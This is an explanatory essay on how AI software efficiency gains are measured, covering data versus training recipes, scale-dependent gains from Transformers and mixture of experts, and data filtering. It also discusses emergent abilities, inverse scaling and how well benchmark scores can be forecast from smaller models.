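There is good evidence that developers differ as much as Whitfill fears. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares Gopher, from 2021, with two openly published model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings with roughly a tenth of the compute, and no method described in the Gopher paper obviously explains the gap.

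Magic, a small company building AI for coding and AI research, reports a larger gap. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares Magic's recipe with those of leading open-weight base models, which anyone can download and which have had only pre-training. Magic trained its own models at several budgets up to 1.6e24 FLOP and measured their loss on text kept out of training. It then fitted a curve to these results to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival. The recipe would need 29 to 48 times less compute on private computer code, 12 to 22 times less on mathematics papers, and 62 to 120 times less on computer science papers.

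Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the network design, training procedure and data. Its efficiency has risen 505-fold since late 2024, but part of that was catching up, because its starting recipe was about 6 to 24 times less efficient than those of the open models. Part of the remaining advantage may reflect different aims. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the rivals, was trained on about 675 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time, a ratio better suited to saving compute when running the model than when training it. Even so, a tenfold gap between developers in the same month equals two years of progress at the 2024 paper's rate, so the date is a poor guide to software quality.

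Benchmarks also bias the estimates upward, because developers train for well-known tests and have had more chance to do so with newer models. The index that MIRI used gives much of its weight to recent tests of agents using tools, a skill that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Anson Ho makes only a small deduction for this, because models also improve somewhat at tasks that nobody tuned them for.

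The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to estimate a trend. Most of the figures above therefore include some of its benefits but little of the compute used for it, and Ho and colleagues' 2024 study includes neither. Epoch AI lists one direct estimate, a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from the first reasoning models on mathematics and science benchmarks. This was a single jump, so it gives no yearly rate.

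### Better data or better recipes?

If software improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Both are Transformers, and the differences in their designs don't seem large enough to explain a gain of that size. Anson Ho concludes that better data accounts for most of the gain, along with a few innovations that help more at larger scale.

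The way developers work supports this. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training procedure as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it is a far better model. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text aimed at the tasks people test. One supplier of such material, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from this targeted data rather than from better algorithms. Estimates that count everything except compute as "algorithms" can't distinguish the two.

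An experiment from September 2026 separated the effects of training recipes and data. It used one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest pair was GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was the recipe of OLMo-2, a fully open model, and UltraFineWeb, a much larger dataset that its makers filtered with a program trained to recognise useful text.

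The researchers trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and data. Comparing losses would have been unfair because the models were trained on different text, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. To calculate the compute-equivalent gain, they found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched the older one's score.

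At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to 3.7 times as much. These gains equal 1.51-fold growth a year from data and 1.24-fold from recipes. Changing both together gave 1.57-fold growth a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

Growth of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years. If the separate gains had simply multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. The experimenters describe data and recipe improvements as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. The shortfall suggests that the improvements overlap more than that result implies.

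A rough calculation from a different source gives a similar yearly rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, examines nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay suggests dividing this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from learning methods and 8-fold from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they give a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

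The same essay warns against counting an improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of chip capacity in use falls from 60% to 40% because more chips are harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore it to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold software gain. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips at full value would count that gain twice by also multiplying by 1.5.

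The experiment's figure of 1.57-fold is well below the 2024 estimate of threefold, and the experimenters give several reasons why it may miss part of the progress. They used only public recipes and web text, with no synthetic data or expert-written material, and had limited means to tune each recipe's settings. They also left out reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the last two years. The choice of tests also affects the results. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests asked easy questions in ordinary English, which gave the Pile's variety little chance to help.

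Their split between data and recipes may not apply to large models either, since the experiment's largest compute budget was 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. A small model can learn only so much, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text. A large one may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Much of the work on recipes has gone into keeping very large runs stable and fitting them into memory, which saves no compute on a small run that would have worked anyway.

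## Do efficiency gains stay the same size as models grow?

The estimates above give software progress as a single multiplier, which assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Many minor refinements seem to work this way. But the biggest change of the past decade, the switch to the Transformer, seems to save a larger proportion in larger runs, while filtering data seems to save a smaller one. Some of the estimated software progress may therefore come from applying more compute to old ideas rather than from a steady flow of new ones.

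### The gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function, f(C). With compute C/f(C), the new recipe can match a model trained on the old recipe with compute C. For a scale-dependent improvement, f(C) changes with C.

Suppose two recipes are equally good at 1e18 FLOP. To halve the loss above the irreducible floor, the old recipe needs 20 times as much compute and the new one needs only ten times as much:

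| Loss above the floor | Old recipe (FLOP) | New recipe (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1e18 | 1e18 | 1× |
| 0.4 | 2e19 | 1e19 | 2× |
| 0.2 | 4e20 | 1e20 | 4× |
| 0.1 | 8e21 | 1e21 | 8× |
| 0.05 | 1.6e23 | 1e22 | 16× |

Researchers would find no benefit from the new recipe if they compared the two at 1e18 FLOP, but a 16-fold gain if they trained the new one with 1e22 FLOP.

People often conflate two ways of measuring a gain, and these also give different answers here. A new-recipe model trained with 1e20 FLOP matches an old-recipe model trained with four times as much compute. But if the old-recipe model is the one trained with 1e20 FLOP, the new recipe can match it with 2.9 times less compute, a smaller gain.

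### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put back one older component at a time. For each version, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute it needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

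| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer way of encoding word order (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW for SGD) | 1.67× |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

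None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, word-order encoding, rescaling and learning-rate schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an older kind of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory). Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but they measured 7.9.

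They explain the shortfall by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who tested old parts one by one in a modern car would therefore overrate each new part. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, while curves fitted to many runs give 1.33 and 7.9.

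Some improvements are hard to test in very small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other work. Adding better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a design called mixture of experts raises the small-scale total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is still nearly 300 times larger.

### Why Transformers gain from scale

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. To compare how the two scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law in compute, C, to the rest. The remaining loss fell as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

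With those exponents, halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. On the fitted curves, this ratio grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, so the refinements made since 2017 barely changed the slope.

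Some outside evidence supports the size of the gap. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared the training compute of published translation systems and put the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

The other scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between parameters and text to Chinchilla's. Kaplan's rule does little harm in small runs but trains large models on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues used a formula, rather than an experiment, to estimate that the gain from switching is about 1.2-fold at 1e20 FLOP and sevenfold at 1e23. The formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. It's unclear how many developers ever followed Kaplan's rule.

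Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023, though well below the largest runs of that year:

| Source of gain | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352× |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| All the scale-independent changes | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many minor inventions or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference. Articles from 2026 often quote a figure of more than 20,000, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and from runs larger than 1.3e22 FLOP.

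If this account is right, developers with large budgets have gained far more from new methods than those with small ones. At 1e16 FLOP, the same inventions raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law alone would give over ten years.

### How far the evidence stretches

The largest of these training runs used roughly 1e17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the effect of scale on efficiency gains may itself change at larger scales. Curves that spread apart between 1e16 and 1e17 FLOP could run parallel at higher compute.

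Small errors in slope also produce very large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the curves fixed to the losses measured at 1e16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so the conclusion about where the gains came from is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

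Poor tuning could also create a difference in slope. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap.

The speed-up from a newer optimiser can shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to the AdamW optimiser, some of which were claimed to be twice as fast. Part of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Tuning just the learning rate in one widely copied set-up made AdamW itself twice as fast. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

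This apparent fading with scale may reflect how researchers tuned the larger models rather than any limit of the optimisers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady speed-up of about 1.4-fold for the same type of optimiser, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This required a careful rule for adjusting the settings as the model grew. With a cruder rule, the speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1-fold.

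Scale-dependence doesn't explain all recent progress either. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share a recipe but use more compute each year. In this example, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because the gap between Transformers and LSTMs widens in larger runs. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

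Both rates are correct. An LSTM would need more and more extra compute to keep up, but nobody in the example invents anything after the first year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar case, where the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because training runs get bigger. In a study that used old networks as the baseline, this would appear as software progress of about 39% a year. The essay argues that much of the progress Ho and colleagues estimated comes from this effect.

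The choice of baseline matters most to forecasters who expect compute growth to slow. The 63% rate would fall with it, but gains from new scale-independent inventions could continue.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore hold far more parameters than an ordinary, or dense, model, which uses all its parameters on every token, without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a constant twofold gain to mixture of experts, a figure taken from earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this figure is too low and that the gain grows with compute.

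In 2022, by contrast, one study had found that the advantage over dense models narrowed with scale, and another that large dense models might overtake mixture-of-experts models. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attribute these results to the earlier work having trained models of every size on the same amount of text and made each expert as large as the layer it replaced. Mixture-of-experts models need more text before they become competitive, but then improve faster as text is added, so a fixed amount of text puts the larger ones at a disadvantage.

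Krajewski and colleagues ran over 100 experiments, varying the amount of text and the size of the experts. Their fitted formula implies that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1e20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the gain exceeds 40-fold above 1e25 FLOP. The 40-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 3.7 billion parameters. Another reason to doubt the formula's predictions for very large runs is that its irreducible loss is 0.47, while most other fits put it between 1.7 and 2.0.

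Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct test in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models and found that the gain rose as a power law in compute, and also rose as each token used a smaller share of the experts. From runs of up to 3e20 FLOP, they predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token. They then trained such a model, with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion active per token), and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better on a range of tasks with about a seventh of the compute.

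This confirms the size of the gain at one large scale, but a single comparison can't show how quickly the gain grows. The two teams also disagree more about the size than about the trend, with one finding a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP and the other just over sevenfold at 1e22. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the gain only doubles while compute grows 100,000-fold. If so, using a constant multiplier would cause much smaller errors for mixture of experts than for the switch from LSTMs.

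### Data filtering

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect and train on the part that looks useful. Filtering helps a lot when compute is scarce, but a large training run has to repeat the remaining text many times.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering training data still helps as compute grows. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 50% and 2% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time, then measured loss on cleaner text, including educational pages. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any of the filtered versions.

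Large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words on each of a set of additional web pages and mixed these pages into the sample. This made the smallest model worse. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Even in that case, its loss was still falling when training ended. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, and a larger model seems able to use this while distinguishing shuffled text from normal writing.

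Filtering will probably remain worthwhile for some time. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would start to outperform text from a standard filter at around 1e30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4. They base this on pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and they didn't test synthetic data or later stages of training. The advantage of a strict filter can start to shrink much earlier. For models trained on images and captions, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best with little compute, but looser filters worked better as compute grew.

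A developer can loosen the filter for each larger run, so better data can still help as models grow. But a multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold for larger runs. The 12-fold data gain described in the previous section came from runs of 1e19 FLOP, where strict filtering helps most.

### What the unit cannot express

Changes in slope are a measurement problem that larger experiments could in principle solve. Other problems come from the definition of effective compute.

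Multiplying the efficiency gains of successive years assumes that each improvement still helps later models. Suppose a data filter triples the efficiency of small models one year, and a new set of practice problems triples efficiency on mathematics tests the next. Multiplying these gives a ninefold gain, but a large model used for writing software might get neither improvement. Forecasts that multiply such gains over many years will be too high. This objection applies more strongly to data work aimed at particular model sizes or tests than to changes to the network itself, since Transformers and mixture of experts have kept their advantage as models have grown.

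Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a larger one, can reproduce an existing ability with less compute but doesn't help a developer build a more capable model. The formula doesn't account for this limit. Suppose the best existing model used 1e25 FLOP and a distilled copy nearly matches it with 3e23, a compute-equivalent gain of about 33. By the formula, a developer who spent 1e25 FLOP on distillation would have an effective compute of 3.3e26, but there is no model of that quality to imitate. Epoch AI accepts that the usual definition partly fails in this case.

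Distillation also links progress in small models to the size of the largest ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. Each larger model gives developers a better teacher for their small ones. If so, part of this apparent efficiency progress is a delayed effect of using more compute on the largest models.

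**New paradigms.** Suppose researchers discover a form of AI in which doubling compute improves capability as much as multiplying it by 1,000 does today. Ten times the compute is about 3.3 doublings, so it would bring as much improvement as ten billion times the compute under current methods. Effective compute would rise by ten orders of magnitude if measured against today's recipe, but by only one if measured against the new recipe. If no amount of compute could bring today's methods to the new level, f(C) would be undefined there. Hernandez and Brown faced a mild version of this problem when they tried to account for capabilities that earlier methods had never reached.

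### When one number is enough

A single multiplier works well for comparing two similar recipes over a limited range of compute. For example, it works for the refinements that separate the retro Transformer from the modern one, because the two models' curves are nearly parallel over the range tested. A company planning a run ten times larger than its last can check whether a gain depends on scale by measuring it at several smaller budgets.

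A single small test can make a technique look worse or better than it would be in a larger model. Sanderson and colleagues found that techniques they expected to need large amounts of compute made their smaller test model worse and gave no net benefit in the larger one. By contrast, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and says that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

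For longer comparisons, an efficiency figure needs to specify the amount of compute as well as the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues measured an eightfold efficiency gain over an LSTM at a loss of 5.3. An equivalent figure for Grok 4 would depend on how an LSTM performs with billions of times more compute than they used in any of their experiments.

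## Which language tasks improve predictably with scale?

Average scores over many tasks rise fairly predictably with training compute, but scores on single tasks are much harder to forecast. Some rise steadily, others stay at the level of guessing and then jump, and a few fall before they recover. The scoring method and the training text each account for part of this variation.

### From loss to a score

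Unlike the loss, a benchmark score depends only on whether certain answers are right. Suppose each task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 11% of the tasks (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it completes 60%.

A perfectly smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a jump in the score. In this made-up example, the loss on each step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the chance of getting a step right is e^(−loss):

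| Compute | Loss per step | Steps right | Ten-step tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 100× | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000× | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. The ability would seem to appear between 10 and 1,000 times that model's compute, even though the loss changed gradually.

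Scores can also stay flat. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and a model near 100% has little room to improve. Between those levels, the score changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so the right answer can gain probability without affecting the score.

A score falls when better prediction of ordinary text leads to worse answers. For example, if most writing on a subject repeats a popular myth, a model that imitates that writing more closely will repeat the myth more often.

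### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
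| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3e22 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3e22 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 3.1e23 |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0e23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5e24 |

Some of the jumps were very large. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews one set of results in which accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Failure at one scale also didn't always predict failure at a larger one. GPT-3's developers suggested that its network design might explain why it couldn't compare word meanings, but PaLM, a Google model with broadly the same design and about eight times the compute, did better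 than chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from how answers are scored. They used the same arithmetic as the ten-step example. If the chance of getting one token right is p, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. When L is large, this stays near zero until p is close to 1.

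"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The jumps became smooth improvements when the scoring counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability.

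Partial credit can also mislead. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and Berti and colleagues point out that a model answering 2,724 may have only one token wrong although it is off by 7,000. Someone who needs correct sums cares about the exact answer, but forecasters can use partial credit to detect an ability before it shows up in the exact score.

Some jumps also remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and several other tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then rose quickly. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the same pattern appeared when they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, or the Brier score, which squares the gap between the predicted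 probabilities and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps disappeared under the Brier score in another family of models, LaMDA, so whether a jump appears depends on the task and the models as well as the metric.

Some tasks are also impossible for a small network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric removes that limit, but a purpose-built task is weak evidence of how often such limits matter in real use.

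Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small Transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models had to add longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

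The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They also appeared in a more realistic test, in which the researchers reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored nearly zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Nobody knows whether the largest models vary as much between runs, because training hundreds of them would cost too much.

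Most of this evidence comes from a few model families. Berti and colleagues report a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of over 5,000 entries on a public leaderboard, covering 12 benchmarks. No benchmark showed a sharp jump in scores with model size. Scores rose, levelled off and sometimes dipped, and they varied a lot between models of the same size. This doesn't rule out jumps within a single family, because averaging over so many developers and training recipes would blur a jump that occurs at a different size in each family.

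### Tasks that got worse with scale

In 2022 a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse. McKenzie and colleagues described the 11 winning tasks in a 2023 paper and suggested four causes:

- **Memorised text.** Larger models know more famous phrases by heart. When a prompt asks for a well-known saying with a different last word, they are more likely to write the usual ending.
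- **Bad examples in the training text.** Larger models imitate common human errors more faithfully.
- **An easier task inside the real one.** A medium-sized model may learn to do the easy part and ignore the rest, while a small model guesses.
- **Misleading examples in the prompt.** The examples are correct but also fit a wrong rule, and larger models are better at picking up the rule.

Many of the declines reversed in larger models. A Google team led by Jason Wei tested PaLM, which used about five times the compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance still got worse with scale on only four of the 11 tasks, and on six it followed a U-shape, falling and then rising. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering improved some results further. OpenAI reported a similar reversal with GPT-4 in judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome.

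The third cause explains a U-shape well, because a large enough model can do the whole task. Zhao and colleagues found another possible cause. In one of their artificial tasks, average accuracy fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Opposite trends can also cancel out. Berti and colleagues describe cases where performance on hard questions follows a U-shape with scale while performance on easy ones follows an inverted U, so the average stays flat and then suddenly rises. A forecaster who looked at the two groups separately might predict the rise.

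### How far ahead can a developer forecast a score?

Early studies found that average scores across tasks were much easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In a 2024 paper for Epoch AI, David Owen used results from 11 model families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. When he forecast scores for models with ten times as much compute, his average error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

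Also in 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities explained most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Within each model family, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The researchers used them to predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models' results, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

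*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a simple relationship between loss and task performance. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fitted that relationship closely. Performance on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small changes in method also changed the trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a common-sense test, followed a clean trend in one team's models and an irregular one in another's, partly because the teams gave the models different numbers of answer choices. On a reading test, which training dataset seemed better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code.

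By contrast, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast 12 popular benchmarks with good accuracy. The usual method, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, has two steps: predict loss from compute, then predict the score from loss. Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, skipped the loss and used:

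**−ln(Q) = A/C^α**

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and C is training compute. A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. The scores in the ten-step example follow this formula exactly, since −ln(Q) falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and so on. A rise that looks sudden can therefore be predicted if the smaller models' scores are precise enough to fit the curve.

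Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, with errors from 0.5 on simple science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, their formula was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by more than 4, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

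The difference from Lourie's 39% comes partly from how each team defined success. Lourie and colleagues looked for a nearly straight line after a simple transformation, so they counted an S-shaped rise as a failure, while the Apple formula allows one. The Apple team also used one recipe and one mix of data for its main results, and chose fewer, more popular benchmarks.

The Apple team fitted the formula only to scores at least five points above chance, so it can forecast how a score will rise once a model beats chance, but not when the model will start to do so. When the team trained models on an older collection of web pages instead, their scores in code and mathematics stayed at chance, so forecasts also depend on keeping the same mix of training data. The team's largest training runs used about 4e22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

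Other studies suggest roughly how far ahead such forecasts can reach. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted how often models would solve problems on one benchmark. Its forecasts were useful when the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable when it had less. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its average performance on a set of programming problems, although some individual problems didn't follow the trend.

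A more flexible predictor can help, because an average loss doesn't show which tokens a model has learned. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, including the model's confidence on individual tokens, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. A standard S-shaped curve had an error of 3.6 points, even with the true future loss as input. Such predictions are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but forecasting a model 1,000 times larger is harder.

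Some of the noise in small models may come from poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters under many different settings. They couldn't find a reliable scaling law even for loss with 4 or 16 settings for each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. They also cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This no longer holds when the data change, which is a serious problem for forecasting commercial models because developers change their data with every generation.

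Taken together, these studies suggest a rough way to sort tasks:

| Response to more compute | Examples | Forecasts from smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Early, fairly steady rise | Simple science questions, everyday common sense, trivia | Good over a modest increase in compute |
| Long period near zero or chance, then a fast rise | Multi-digit arithmetic, MMLU in early models | Poor until some models beat chance |
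| Fall, then recovery | Several Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | Often wrong about the direction |
| No progress without suitable data | Code and mathematics after training on ordinary web pages | Unreliable if the data changes |

### Recall and reasoning

Tasks also differ in whether they need a larger model or more training text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) compared factual questions with code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning. At each of nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, they trained models of different sizes and found which size gave the lowest loss on the correct answers. Compared with the usual balance between parameters and tokens, factual questions did best with more parameters and code did best with more tokens.

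The original training mix contained nearly three times as much factual text as code, which could have caused the difference, so Roberts and colleagues varied the shares at the smallest budget. They raised code from about 11% to over 80% and factual text from 22% to 85%. A larger share of either kind of text raised the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code.

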